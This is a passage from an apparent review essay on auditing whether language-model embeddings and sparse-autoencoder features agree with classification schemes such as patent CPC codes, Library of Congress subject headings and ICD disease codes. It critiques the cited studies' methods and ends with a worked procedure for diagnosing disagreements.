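Nobody checked whether the neighbors were relevant. The 3,000 patents had 30,000 neighbors in total, and about 1,900 more of them were in other classes under the hyperbolic model than under the Euclidean model. Each of those 1,900 took the place of a neighbor from the patent's own class, so the hyperbolic model is an advance if most of them are useful to an examiner, but worse if most are unrelated to the patent. Subramanian and colleagues concede that crossing a class boundary is "a structural measure only" and suggest expert review as a next step, but they still describe the extra neighbors as genuine prior art.

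Neighbors picked at random would score far higher on this measure than the hyperbolic model's 18.8 percent. If the patents fell into three classes of equal size, for example, a random neighbor would be in another class 67 percent of the time. Even with three unequal classes, random neighbors would score above 18.8 percent unless one class held about 90 percent of the patents.

A simpler explanation for both results is that the hyperbolic model lost more information when it compressed the embeddings. That loss would make the clusters fit the CPC less well and put more unrelated patents among the neighbors. In the table, both trained models agreed with the CPC less than the untrained embeddings did, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A real reorganization by technique could produce the same numbers, but the training only rewarded the model for rebuilding embeddings from a shorter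 list, not for finding relevant patents in other classes.

The researchers suggest that patents on broad concepts end up near the center of the hyperbolic space, close to patents from many classes. This explanation is also a reason for caution because, if it is right, the same few vague patents might repeatedly turn up as neighbors. An auditor could check this by counting how often each patent appears in the 3,000 lists.

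Some of the crossings may not be discoveries, even if the patents are relevant. Two patents with different main codes can share a secondary one, and an examiner who searched under the shared code would find both. A stricter count would include only neighbors that share no code with the patent.

Subramanian and colleagues give one example. For a patent called "Transaction Flow Visualization", from a general computing class, the hyperbolic model retrieved patents on risk assessment and compliance from a business software class. The match is plausible, but one example can't show that such matches are typical or that the Euclidean model would have missed this one.

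Their description of the CPC is also too dismissive. Patent offices use the codes for administrative work, such as sending applications to the right examiner. But a USPTO presentation on classification (2018) describes the codes as representing "technical subject matter", and the rules for assigning multiple codes are meant to help people search. Low agreement with the CPC therefore counts at least somewhat against a model until other evidence explains it.

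### What citations could settle

EPO examiners, rather than inventors or applicants, supply most of the citations in European patents, according to *Patent Classifications as Indicators of Intellectual Organization* (2009). They also grade the citations. An X or Y citation bears on whether the invention is new or inventive, while an A citation only describes the technical background. *Citation-Driven Multi-View Training for Patent Embeddings* (2026) presents a benchmark of 10,000 patents that scores these grades separately. Each patent has at least one relevant document graded X or Y, and the average is 6.6 relevant documents of any grade.

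With such data, an auditor could take every cited patent that shares no class with the patent citing it and count how many each model places among the citing patent's nearest neighbors. Randomly chosen neighbors would score very low on this test, because hardly any of them would be cited.

*DAPFAM* (Ayaou, Cavallucci and Chibane, 2025) used citations to test patent searches for 1,247 inventions in a collection of about 45,000. It separated cited patents that shared a three-character IPC class with the query from those that didn't. Search quality was about five times lower for patents that shared no class, and embeddings lost their usual advantage over keyword matching.

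Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings*, found a similar gap when they tested 22 embedding models on 113,148 patents on technology for people with disabilities. They grouped the patents by broad categories such as mobility and vision instead of by patent class. Of the 46,069 patents they used as queries, 7,501 cited a patent in another category, and the models' search quality was 55 to 65 percent lower for those citations than for citations within a category. Part of the gap may be unavoidable, because patents from different fields probably have less in common even when one cites the other. Still, embeddings are least reliable for connections across classes, so it would be risky to assume that a model's extra neighbors from other classes are good matches.

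Examiners find many citations by searching within classes, so a relevant patent in a class that nobody searched will not be cited. Subramanian and colleagues most want to find these patents, but a model that correctly identifies them could get no credit when scored against citations.

Blind expert review would fill this gap. The auditor would mix neighbors from both models with random patents from the same outside classes, hide where each patent came from, and ask examiners to grade them as X, Y, A or irrelevant. The hyperbolic model would have to find more relevant patents from other classes than the Euclidean model does. The auditor would also count how many relevant patents from the original class the hyperbolic model missed but the Euclidean model found.

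### Ten fields of technology

Subramanian and colleagues also tested their method on ten fields, from drugs to electric vehicles, with 5,000 patents each. It scored higher in fields with more patents per CPC subgroup, the finest level of the scheme, with a correlation of 0.715. Electric vehicles had 3.18 patents per subgroup and the highest score, while semiconductors had 1.28 and were in the low-scoring group.

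The correlation is based on only ten fields, so its standard 95 percent interval is wide, from about 0.15 to 0.93, and the true relationship could be weak or very strong. The researchers call the result preliminary. They also report a correlation of −0.642 between the score and the number of subgroups in a field, but this is hardly separate evidence, because every field has 5,000 patents and the number of patents per subgroup is therefore 5,000 divided by the number of subgroups.

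A bigger problem is that the score counts high agreement with the official codes as good performance, although the researchers had treated low agreement as a virtue in the hyperbolic model. For this part of the study, they used the Euclidean model and gave it credit when its results matched any of a patent's codes. So readers can't use the correlation to predict where the hyperbolic model will find useful patents in other classes, which is how the researchers recommend using it.

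The scoring itself may also favor fields whose subgroups contain many patents. If a match requires two patents to share a subgroup, a patent alone in its subgroup cannot be matched, however good the model is. Shuffling the codes within each field and rescoring the model would show how much of the correlation does not depend on what the model learned.

### Predicting CPC codes

Other researchers train models to assign the codes directly. *Large Language Models, Encoder Architectures and Hybrid Approaches for Patent Classification* (Emer, Lippi and colleagues, 2026) compares encoders, which turn a text into numbers for a classifier, with language models that write out the codes. The study used 50,250 US patents from 2006 to 2017 for training, 10,000 from 2018 to choose settings and 10,000 from 2019 for testing. Each model read a patent's title and abstract and could assign up to seven CPC subclasses,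 such as G06F for digital data processing.

The best encoder was BERT-for-Patents, which had already been trained on patent text. The best language model was Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters. In the table, micro-F1 pools all decisions and so mostly reflects common classes, while macro-F1 gives every class the same weight.

| Model | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1, Section Y only |
|---|---|---|---|
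| BERT-for-Patents, standard training | 0.592 | 0.208 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B, given a few examples | 0.525 | 0.320 | – |
| BERT-for-Patents, training adjusted for rare classes | 0.616 | 0.410 | 0.443 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | 0.602 | 0.379 | 0.393 |
| Hybrid of the last two | 0.614 | 0.412 | 0.439 |

The hybrid sends the language model the 5 percent of patents that the encoder is least certain about. On those patents, micro-F1 rose from 0.298 to 0.378, but they are too few to change the overall score. Without further training, the encoder also scored higher than the language model on 10,000 European patents. The comparison doesn't cover the strongest models of 2026, because Emer and colleagues limited it to open-weight models with at most 12 billion parameters.

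The researchers also limited each encoder to the 20 subclasses whose official definitions were closest to the patent's text. This lowered the micro-F1 of BERT-for-Patents, with standard training, from 0.592 to 0.449, evidently because the right subclass was often missing from the 20. An auditor who compares a model's concepts only with the official definitions may therefore be testing something different from how examiners use the classes.

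### Why Section Y is harder

All three final models did much worse on Section Y. Most of the CPC sorts inventions by what they are or do, but Section Y adds tags that cut across the ordinary classes. *Can Technology Life-Cycles Be Indicated by Diversity in Patent Classifications?* (2014) uses tags under Y02, for technologies that mitigate climate change, to collect patents on nine materials for solar cells. Such patents also have ordinary classes, such as those for semiconductor devices. An invention can qualify for a climate tag even if its abstract never mentions the climate.

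A patent subclass can be common without grouping similar technologies. Y10T was the third most common subclass in the training data, with 4,290 patents. It covers subjects carried over from the old US classification, so its members share an administrative history rather than a technology, and a model would have little reason to form a single concept for it.

Emer and colleagues suspected that broad classes are harder to predict. They measured a class's breadth by embedding its patents and taking the average distance of each patent from the center of the others. For each class *c*, they then fitted

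F1(*c*) = *α* + *β*₁ breadth(*c*) + *β*₂ log(training patents) + *β*₃ log(test patents) + section effect

The section effect accounts for differences between the CPC's main divisions. For the encoder, *β*₁ was −6.08, so a class that is broader by 0.01 on the distance scale has an F1 about 0.06 lower, even with the same number of training patents. The language model and the hybrid gave similar results.

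Breadth and frequency only partly explain why Section Y's classes are difficult, since the section's effect was still −0.35 after allowing for both. One further reason may be the need to infer an invention's purpose from a short abstract. Another could be changes in how examiners use the tags, especially Y10T, if they assigned it less often as the old US scheme went out of use. The whole formula accounts for about a third of the variation between classes.

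The measure of breadth also comes from a text model. A class can look scattered because its patents are unrelated, or because the embeddings don't capture what they have in common, as might happen with the water pistol and the holy water dispenser. The result shows that a class that is scattered in one model's embeddings is also hard for other models to predict, but not that the class works badly for examiners.

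### Worse labels, better rankings

Researchers often use patent classes to count inventions in a technology and rank the countries or companies that produce them. Emer and colleagues computed these counts and rankings from the models' predicted codes and compared them with those from the official codes. Count error is the sum of the differences in patents per class, as a share of all official assignments. Rank shift is the average number of places a country or company moves between the two rankings.

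| Measure | Encoder | Language model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count error, all classes | 22.0% | 28.5% | 21.1% |
| Count error, Section Y | 53.0% | 71.6% | 56.6% |
| Country rank shift, all classes | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.46 |
| Country rank shift, Section Y | 2.87 | 2.34 | 2.81 |
| Company rank shift, all classes | 2.91 | 2.87 | 3.00 |
| Company rank shift, Section Y | 5.27 | 5.03 | 5.18 |

The language model was the least accurate of the three, yet its rankings were the closest to the official ones in every row. This can happen because a ranking depends on how errors are distributed across countries. Suppose three countries have 100, 80 and 60 patents in a technology. A model that misses 30 percent of each country's patents counts 70, 56 and 42, which leaves the order unchanged. If another model misses only 25 patents, but all from the leading country, it counts 75, 80 and 60, and the leader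 drops to second place.

It isn't clear that the language model's errors were more even, since Emer and colleagues compared only the rankings. Most of the differences are also small. Over all classes, the language model's country rankings were closer by less than a tenth of a place. The errors in Section Y matter more in practice, because researchers and governments use its climate tags to track green technology. All three models miscount patents there by more than half of the official total.

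### How far examiners agree

These scores take the official codes as correct, but a second examiner might have chosen differently. Emer and colleagues say that experts disagree noticeably about codes, and cite Burke and Reitzig (2007), *Measuring Patent Assessment Quality*. But that paper is about whether patents were valid, not how they were classified. Burke and Reitzig compared the EPO's decisions to grant biotechnology patents filed between 1978 and 1987 with its later rulings on challenges to the same patents. They found no convincing evidence that the office had judged technological quality consistently at the two stages.

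A more relevant test is much older. Carpenter, Jones and Oppenheim (1978), in *Consistency of Use of the International Patent Classification*, looked at inventions with both a British and a US patent and compared the IPC codes that each office had assigned. They paired up the closest codes and gave each pair a penalty *S*, from 0 for identical codes to 20 for codes in different classes or subclasses. Over *N* pairs, consistency is

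(20*N* − Σ*S*) / 20*N*

Average agreement was 0.413 for 44 inventions in inorganic chemistry and 0.290 for 51 in biochemistry, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0 for 34 of the 95 inventions.

The formula is strict, giving a score of only 0.5 when one examiner assigns a single code and the other assigns the same code plus a second one. Both offices also treated the IPC as secondary to their national schemes, and Carpenter and colleagues attribute some mismatches to misprints. The figures therefore probably exaggerate disagreement in present-day CPC codes, the main classification in both Europe and the United States.

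In the United States, two contractors assign the first CPC codes to each patent application. Their average error rates between March 2021 and December 2022 were 19 and 27 percent, although their contracts allowed 10 percent, according to the audit *USPTO Needs to Improve Oversight and Implementation of Patent Classification and Routing* (U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, 2023). Examiners are supposed to correct these errors before granting a patent, so labels on granted patents should be more reliable than labels on applications.

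The corrections themselves can be contentious. The auditors examined 17 applications whose codes had been challenged more than four times, and found codes that examiners had removed and later restored, or added and later removed. On average, 399 days passed between the end of the first challenge and the end of the last. These were extreme cases, but they show that even specialists with the full text can find the right class unclear. If a model's output, based only on an abstract, differs from the final code, the difference shouldn't be attributed entirely to the model.

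Without a recent sample of patents that two examiners have classified independently, it is hard to say whether a micro-F1 of 0.616 is far below human performance or fairly close to it.

### Labels from after the patent

Patent offices also reclassify old patents when a class splits or a new one appears, so that one search covers all years. Lafond and Kim found that 40 percent of US patents granted in 1976 had moved to a different main class by 2015. That figure is for the old US scheme, and the rate for the CPC may differ.

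Patent offices can apply a new class to much older patents. The US office created a class for nanotechnology in October 2004, and the oldest patent in it dates from 1975. The reclassification was incomplete, so other early nanotechnology patents may still lack the label. If a model groups one of these with later nanotechnology patents, the grouping may be correct even though the label is missing.

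Similar changes affect the CPC. The EPO's *Have you ever wondered …*, a note for users of its patent database, describes a US application that was published with two CPC codes but has eight more in the database. The EPO updates codes for all versions of an invention together, so a document can receive codes from its counterparts in other countries. Two researchers who download the same patents in different years may therefore test their models against different labels.

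The training patents in Emer and colleagues' comparison go back to 2006 and those in the hyperbolic study to 2004, years before the CPC existed, so the CPC codes on the earliest patents must have been added later. This is harmless if the aim is to reproduce today's scheme, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how examiners saw a technology at the time, or whether a model had detected a new field before the patent office did.

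For such questions, an auditor can compare the codes printed on a patent with its current ones, as in the two-edition test for industry codes. Lafond and Kim did this for US patents granted since 1976 and found that reclassified patents receive more citations than others, even among patents from the same year and original class. An auditor who leaves out reclassified patents would lose many of the most influential ones.

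New classes also allow a fairer test of the claim that a model captures connections missing from the scheme. Lafond and Kim describe earlier work by Érdi and colleagues, who argued that citation clusters could have predicted a US class for fabrics before the office created it in 1997. Subramanian and colleagues' models could be tested in the same way. If patents that the hyperbolic model now groups across class boundaries end up in the same new class more often than those the Euclidean model groups, then the hyperbolic model's disagreement with the current CPC at least partly anticipated changes to the scheme.

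## Library schemes: subject headings and shelf classes

A patent can carry several CPC codes because it only has to appear in search results. A printed book needs a single place on the shelf, so a librarian gives it one shelf class, a number from a scheme such as Dewey or the Library of Congress Classification (LCC) that puts it beside other books on the same subject. The librarian then adds subject headings, standard phrases that readers can search for in the catalogue, for everything else the book is about. A book may have one heading or half a dozen.

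Many libraries take their headings from the Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH), which the Library of Congress maintains alongside the LCC as a separate list. Cataloguers can extend a heading in steps, from "Art, Renaissance" to "Art, Renaissance--Italy", then "Art, Renaissance--Italy--Florence". The rules for doing so have built up over almost 130 years. Miller (2026), in *Validating Library of Congress Subject Headings*, gives the example of "Art, Early Renaissance--Italy--History", which looks sensible but is invalid because "History" may not follow certain kinds of art heading. As with billiard tables in the IPC, a model could know the subject well and still miss the rule.

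### One book, three main classes

*A Hybrid Framework for Subject Analysis* (Liu, Thomale and colleagues, 2025) lists five subject headings for the book *Museum Rhetoric: Building Civic Identity in National Spaces*: museums, national museums, rhetoric, nationalism and cultural property. The Library of Congress Classification puts museums in class A (general works), rhetoric in class P (language and literature) and nationalism in class J (political science). A librarian could justify shelving the book in any of these three classes but has to choose one.

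Suppose a model is given the book's abstract and assigns probabilities of 0.40 to museums, 0.35 to rhetoric and 0.25 to nationalism. The entropy is 1.56 bits, and it stays the same at higher levels of the tree because the three subjects share no broader class. Abstraction alignment would count this as confusion, although all three subjects are correct, as with a hospital record that has several codes. A cruder model that detected only the museum subject would assign all the probability to one class and appear to fit the scheme better.

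The five headings make a fairer test. An auditor can count how many the model recovers, or check whether the book's nearest neighbors share at least one heading with it. The second test needs the usual control with shuffled headings.

Librarians knew about this problem long before language models existed. In *Some Reflections on the State of the Field of Knowledge Organization*, Szostak (2026) recalls entering the field decades ago out of concern that library classification serves interdisciplinary work poorly.

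### German headings, scored twice

*SemEval-2025 Task 5* (D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition among fourteen teams to assign subject headings to records from TIB, Germany's national library for science and technology. The systems chose from 204,739 subjects in the GND, a file that German-speaking libraries share. The data included 123,589 records in English or German, 81,937 of them for training. Each system was given a title and abstract and returned a ranked list of up to 50 headings.

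The organizers first compared the lists with the headings in the catalogue. TIB's subject specialists then judged each system's top 20 suggestions for 122 of the records as correct, technically correct but irrelevant, or wrong. These are the results for the four best systems on the full set of subjects. Precision is the share of the first five suggestions that were right.

| System | Average recall, catalogue | Precision, catalogue | Precision, specialists (correct only) | Precision, specialists (including technically correct) |
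|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annif | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| DUTIR831 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| RUC Team | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| DNB-AI | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Precision was about twice as high when specialists judged the suggestions as when the suggestions were compared with the catalogue. The two figures cover different sets of records, and the catalogue figure could not reach 1 because a typical record has only three or four headings. The specialists may also have been generous, since accepting a listed heading is easier than thinking of one. Even so, many of the suggestions counted as errors were probably good headings that the cataloguer hadn't used.

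About one suggestion in five was technically correct but irrelevant. Such suggestions are clutter for a library, but they are closer to successes in an audit of concepts, because the model has connected the book with a subject it does concern.

Annif ranked first against the catalogue and fourth with the specialists, and DNB-AI did the reverse. Annif relies mostly on older machine-learning methods trained on TIB's records, so it could learn the cataloguers' habits as well as the subjects. DNB-AI had several language models suggest keywords in their own words, based on only 8 to 12 examples, and then matched each keyword to the nearest GND heading. That difference would explain the reversal, though 122 records are too few to be sure.

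### Headings that aren't on the list

Liu and colleagues asked language models for Library of Congress Subject Headings, and the models often produced plausible phrases that weren't in the vocabulary. In an earlier experiment that they cite, only 23.3 percent of GPT-3.5's headings for theses were valid.

The researchers' own test used 2,100 books from the University of North Texas library, 100 from each main class of the LCC. They kept only the first part of each heading, which avoids the rules about endings. DeepSeek-R1 found 69 percent of the cataloguers' headings and GPT-4 found 59 percent, but only 14 percent of DeepSeek-R1's suggestions and 20 percent of GPT-4's matched the cataloguers' headings. Because of cost, the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, for the rest of the work.

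Whenever Llama gave a phrase that wasn't among some 318,500 official terms, a program replaced it with the official term whose embedding was closest.

| Method | Suggestions per book | Recall before and after correction | Precision before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 14.9 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| Three rounds of requests | 32.8 | 0.51 → 0.63 | 0.04 → 0.05 |
| Fine-tuned on the library's records | 33.8 | 0.52 → 0.57 | 0.06 → 0.06 |
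| Told roughly how many headings to give | 3.1 | 0.29 → 0.36 | 0.21 → 0.26 |

The correction gave Llama no new information about the books, so the 9-point gain in the first row is a rough estimate of how much recall the model had lost through wording alone. The fine-tuned version gained less, presumably because it had already learned more of the official terms in training.

Many differences in wording remain. For *Museum Rhetoric*, Llama generated "National identity" and "Cultural heritage", but the catalogue has "nationalism" and "cultural property". Exact matching gives no credit for either, though a librarian might well consider them close. The paper reports a recall of 0.2 for this list, but the list contains two of the catalogue's five headings, "Museums" and "Rhetoric", so the figure should apparently be 0.4. Liu and colleagues warn that a heading isn't necessarily wrong just because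 a cataloguer chose another, and they didn't have people check the results.

### Harvard's old books

In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) prepared a collection of Harvard's scanned books for training language models. They wanted a broad subject for each of 1,075,899 volumes, but only 43 percent had any subject information. In early trials, they had language models sort books using the upper levels of the LCC, Dewey, Thema (a book-trade scheme) and Wikipedia's main topics. The models did best with the LCC.

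The researchers give no figures for these trials. They had expected the LCC to suit the collection because the scheme dates from the 19th century and works best for academic libraries. At least 60 percent of the volumes date from 1820 to 1920, so an old scheme may be the better standard for this collection. The result is therefore stronger evidence of how well the LCC suits these books than of whether models' concepts follow LCC classes.

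Cargnelutti and colleagues then trained a small classifier to choose among 20 main classes of the LCC from a book's title, author, year and language. It agreed with the existing labels for 978 of 1,000 test books. They caution that this measures how well the classifier reproduces existing patterns, not whether the classes are right. The test was also fairly easy because it used only books whose subject information the researchers could translate directly into one main class, which probably left out many books like *Museum Rhetoric*. Over the whole collection, the classifier was least confident about "General works", the class closest to a residual one.

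### From outputs to embeddings

All three studies test a model's outputs, either the headings it writes or the class it picks. A model can give the right heading because it has seen similar catalogue records, and none of the researchers examined how a model represents the subject internally.

The Library of Congress has embedded about 20.3 million catalogue records, according to Newsroom America's *Library of Congress Turns 20 Million Catalog Records Into AI Vectors* (2026), and uses the embeddings to find similar books whose headings a cataloguer might reuse. These embeddings would be a poor choice for an audit because the embedded text includes each record's headings and LCC class, so neighbors would tend to share a class regardless of what the model had learned about the books. An auditor would have to embed only the titles, summaries and tables of contents.

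Awad (2026), in *General Classification for Digital Knowledge*, avoided this problem by embedding only the titles of 500 library books and comparing the result with the librarians' LCC numbers. For each pair of books with similar embeddings, the method finds the smallest class that contains both and counts the books in it:

*D* = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ × (books in the smallest class containing *i* and *j*) / (*n* × Σ *w*ᵢⱼ)

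Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of the pair and *n* is the number of books. If two similar novels share a class of 50 books out of 500, the pair contributes 0.1. If the only class they share is the whole collection, the pair contributes 1. Lower scores mean closer agreement between the embeddings and the scheme.

The LCC scored 0.71, compared with 0.30 for a tree built directly from the embeddings. A flat list scores 1, so the LCC gets 42 percent of the way from a flat list to that tree. The true figure is somewhat higher, because about 8 percent of the books had no usable number and counted as unplaced. Titles are also limited evidence, and a librarian with the book in hand knows much more.

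Awad's main aim was to generate a new scheme from embeddings, and that scheme's score on the same books shows how misleading such scores can be. It scored 0.44, much better than the LCC. But Awad had built it from 10,000 scientific papers, and most of the books, including the Harry Potter novels, were at first placed in a class called "Image generation and editing". The program later split that class, which improved the score but still left no sensible place for fiction. Awad also used the same embeddings to place the books and to measure how similar they were. Awad doesn't count the result as a win over the LCC.

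On a larger set of 3,000 books, Awad used a corrected score that also penalizes classes for mixing dissimilar works. Among existing schemes, the LCC scored best when each book had 10 neighbors, and a version of Dewey scored best when it had 20 or 50. An auditor who tried only one number of neighbors could therefore misjudge which library scheme a model resembles.

No published study seems to compare a model's SAE features with a library scheme. Subject headings would suit such a study better than shelf classes, because a book can have several headings, just as a text can activate several features. For example, an auditor could run the model on the abstract of *Museum Rhetoric* and look for separate features for museums, rhetoric and nationalism.

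### The heading "Illegal aliens"

Some headings are disputed because of what they imply about people. "Aliens" was one of the oldest headings in the LCSH, according to the Library of Congress, and "Illegal aliens" was a narrower heading beneath it. In 2014, students at Dartmouth College came across the narrower heading during research and began campaigning against it (Roll Call, *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term ‘Illegal Aliens’*, 2016).

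In March 2016 the Library of Congress agreed to change the subject headings "Aliens" and "Illegal aliens." It had concluded that readers often misunderstood the first and that then second had become pejorative, according to its statement in Small Town Immigration's *Library of Congress to Cancel the Subject Heading “Illegal Aliens”* (2016). "Noncitizens" would replace "Aliens," and cataloguers would use "Noncitizens" together with "Unauthorized immigration" in place of "Illegal aliens."

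A few months later the House of Representatives told the library to keep the old term so that its headings would match the wording of federal law, as Ros reported for CityLab. The change stalled for five years. Some libraries, including the University of Wisconsin's, planned their own replacements, according to UWM Libraries.

The library finally announced the change in November 2021, with "Illegal immigration" in place of "Unauthorized immigration". The American Library Association's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive ‘Illegal aliens’ Subject Headings* (2021) called the old headings "both outdated and dehumanizing". According to *Illegal aliens (Library of Congress Subject Heading)*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, Senators Ted Cruz and Mike Braun called the decision Orwellian, while some librarians found the new wording dehumanizing too.

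### Seven divisions for Christianity

A scheme can also favor a viewpoint through its structure. Dewey divides religion (the 200s) into ten parts. Seven of them, the 220s through the 280s, cover the Bible and Christianity, and all other religions share the 290s.

This affects any measure that uses the tree. Judaism is at 296, while the Hebrew Bible is at 221, among the numbers for the Christian Bible. The path between them has four links and runs through religion as a whole. Buddhism, at 294.3, is only three links from Judaism. A model that places Judaism closer to its own scripture than to Buddhism would lose points. If an auditor averages scores over the ten divisions, Christianity counts for seven tenths of the result.

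The library scholar Hope Olson argued in *The Power to Name* (2002) that schemes which claim to be universal treat one group's outlook as the norm and push other people's subjects to the margins. Readers see only the finished catalogue, so the arrangement looks neutral.

Cataloguers have practical reasons not to revise headings and class numbers. Awad points out that class codes are on spine labels and in catalogue records, links and conversion tables, so a renumbering invalidates all of them. Headings are easier to change because they exist only in records, but even the 2016 plan to change "Illegal aliens" meant revising about 6,900 records, and thousands of local libraries depend on the Library of Congress for their records. *Open-access Dewey Decimal Classification (DDC)*, an encyclopedia article, notes that the maintainers of classification schemes in general may also lack the means to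 keep them up to date. Dewey's numbers for religion made more sense in the 19th-century American libraries that first used them, which had far more books on Christianity than on any other religion.

Despite the reluctance to change subject headings, thousands do change every year and hardly anyone notices, a librarian told the Kansas City Public Library in *‘Illegal Aliens’ No More*. For example, "Cookery" became "Cooking".

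A scheme that replaces an old one also reflects a viewpoint. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026), a paper on preparing scientific texts for AI training, merges Dewey-style codes because they are too fine-grained and partly outdated. The new grouping puts military science under engineering, whereas Dewey puts it under the social sciences. Many historians and political scientists would prefer Dewey's choice.

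### Wording and membership

If a model in 2020 labelled a book "Illegal aliens", its label matched the Library of Congress heading. But the model may have learned the phrase from catalogue records and federal law, along with the outlook that the critics objected to. A model that wrote "undocumented immigrants" would have scored worse, although many newspapers and libraries already preferred that term. A correction step like the one Liu and colleagues used would hide this difference, because it replaces the model's phrase with the nearest official one. Anyone who audits a model for its viewpoint should therefore keep the uncorrected output.

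The auditor should also check separately which books the model groups together. Suppose an SAE feature was active on exactly the 100 books with the heading "Illegal aliens", so its F1 was 1. After the change, those books and, say, 900 others have the heading "Noncitizens". The feature's recall against the new heading is 0.1 and its F1 is 0.18, although neither the model nor the books have changed. The auditor can recover most of the match by requiring both "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration", provided that few other books have both headings.

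Comparing a model with old and new editions is less conclusive for subject headings than for industry codes, because usage doesn't move in one direction. In spring 2026 the US government launched a website about immigrants at Aliens.gov (Kaur, 2026, *Trump’s new ‘Aliens’ website exploits UFO intrigue to demean immigrants*). A model that uses "aliens" could be following old catalogues or new official language.

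Institutions can also disagree at the same time. On August 27, 2026, an executive order directed US agencies to call Lake Ontario "Lake America". The Library of Congress proposed the new heading on September 3 and approved it on September 11 without a comment period, according to Fox's post on a librarians' blog, *Library of Congress* (2026). In its *Tentative Monthly List 09 LCSH 2 (September 2026)* (2026), the library cited a 1947 law on standardizing place names. Two weeks later, Canada's national library told its staff to stop using the American heading and created its own for "Lake Ontario", according to Librarianship.ca's *Library and Archives Canada adds “Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)”* (2026).

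A model that writes "Lake Ontario" now matches one national library's heading but not another's, perhaps only because its training ended before September. An auditor who compared groups of books instead of names would find no disagreement, because both headings cover the same books.

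## How to tell what a disagreement means

A model and a classification scheme can disagree for at least six reasons. The method for reading the model's concepts may have failed, the model may have learned something wrong, or people may have misapplied the labels. The scheme may be outdated, it may divide its subject more or less finely than the model does, or it may sort by a different principle.

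Similar disagreements can have different causes. The CIFAR-100 classifier confused sharks with whales, which follows a workable principle, though not the biological one. Confusing elephants with mushrooms, however, is just a mistake. Likewise, a company can end up with a code that doesn't fit its business because the scheme is outdated or because the label is.

Low recall is just as ambiguous, since it can come from absorption in the SAE or from a feature narrower than the class. Coders' use of "unspecified" codes can also make a valid feature seem active on the wrong patients.

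### A procedure

An auditor can test the causes in the order below, starting with the reading method because the other tests depend on it. Model error comes last because it is too easy to assume, and it needs evidence of its own.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading method | Look for the class another way, such as with a linear probe or by questioning the model | The other method finds the class in new items, but not when the labels are shuffled |
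| Labels | Have two people reclassify disputed and undisputed items without seeing the model's answers | They reject the existing label much more often for disputed items |
| Level of detail | Merge the model's groups, then the scheme's classes, and score again | The disagreement disappears, and random mergers remove much less of it |
| Outdated scheme | Score the model against a newer edition | The disagreement disappears in the classes that changed, by more than mergers alone would explain |
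| Different principle | Score the model against a rival arrangement with equally fine classes | The rival fits better, including for classes outside the original dispute |
| Model error | Compare both groupings on an outside criterion that suits the purpose | The scheme's grouping does better, or the model's grouping comes from an accident of the data, like the 1 July feature |

If no test gives a clear result, the disagreement remains unexplained. Several causes can also combine, so the auditor should record how many disagreements each one accounts for. The auditor should also check undisputed items. Labels can be wrong where the model agrees with them, so rereading only the disputed items will make the model look better than it is.

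The first test often changes the result. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for two common local protein shapes, helices and strands, in a model that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. The best single SAE feature for strands had an F1 of 0.51, while a linear probe reached 0.82. For helices, the scores were 0.73 and 0.85. A probe that used all the SAE's features recovered about 97 percent of the original probe's F1, so most of the information was in the SAE but spread over several features. Peng and colleagues describe a similar result for text, where logistic regression, prompting and two other simple methods detected 500 concepts better than an SAE did.

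One remedy is to reserve features for known classes, as ALIGNSAE does. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues) does this for protein functions and also trains the features on the logical links between those functions, so agreement with the labels is again circular.

Jedryszek and colleagues also tested whether the model uses what their probes found. The strand probe had an F1 of 0.78 on new proteins, but adding its direction to the model's activations produced no measurable increase in strands at any of the 13 layers they tried. The same kind of edit did produce more helices. They suspect that the model stores information about strands in a separate record of pairs of positions, which their edits couldn't reach.

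### An invented example: strokes

Suppose an auditor embeds hospital notes with a language model, takes 200 notes coded as stroke, and finds each one's ten nearest neighbors among notes on other diseases. ICD-10 classifies stroke as a circulatory disease, but for 170 of the 200 notes, most of the neighbors are about nervous system diseases.

The auditor first checks whether the reading method caused the disagreements. Stroke and neurology wards often share note templates, which could make their embeddings more similar. Removing the template text reduces the number of disagreements to 150. A linear probe trained on other diseases also groups nearly all of the remaining notes with the nervous system, so the reading method explains only 20 cases.

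Next, two coders reread all 200 notes without seeing the model's groupings. They find that 12 of the 150 disputed notes, and none of the other 50, describe a transient ischemic attack, a brief blockage whose symptoms pass. ICD-10 does place this condition under the nervous system, so these 12 are labelling errors, which leaves 138 disagreements.

Level of detail doesn't explain the rest. When the auditor includes the other stroke notes in the search, 131 of the 138 notes have another stroke note as their closest neighbor. The model therefore has a group for stroke at the same level as the ICD, and the disagreement is about which larger category that group belongs to.

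ICD-11 moved stroke to diseases of the nervous system, so the model's placement of all 138 notes matches the newer edition. The auditor also tests 100 notes on kidney disease caused by high blood pressure, which both editions place under the circulatory system. The model puts 82 of them with other kidney diseases. A preference for grouping diseases by the damaged organ explains both results, while the age of ICD-10 could explain only the first.

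The auditor still has to check whether this preference does any harm. Suppose the hospital wants to identify patients at risk of a heart attack. A model that had missed the connection between strokes and blood vessels should do worse on stroke patients than on patients with other circulatory diseases. The auditor trains a classifier on the embeddings and gets an AUROC of 0.71 for the stroke patients and 0.72 for the others, so there is no sign of an error that matters for this purpose. An AUROC of 0.55 for stroke patients would have been a reason to suspect one.

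Of the original 170 disagreements, 20 came from the reading method, 12 from the labels and 138 from a different principle. Judged by the total alone, the model would have seemed to misunderstand strokes badly.

### Proteins with missing labels

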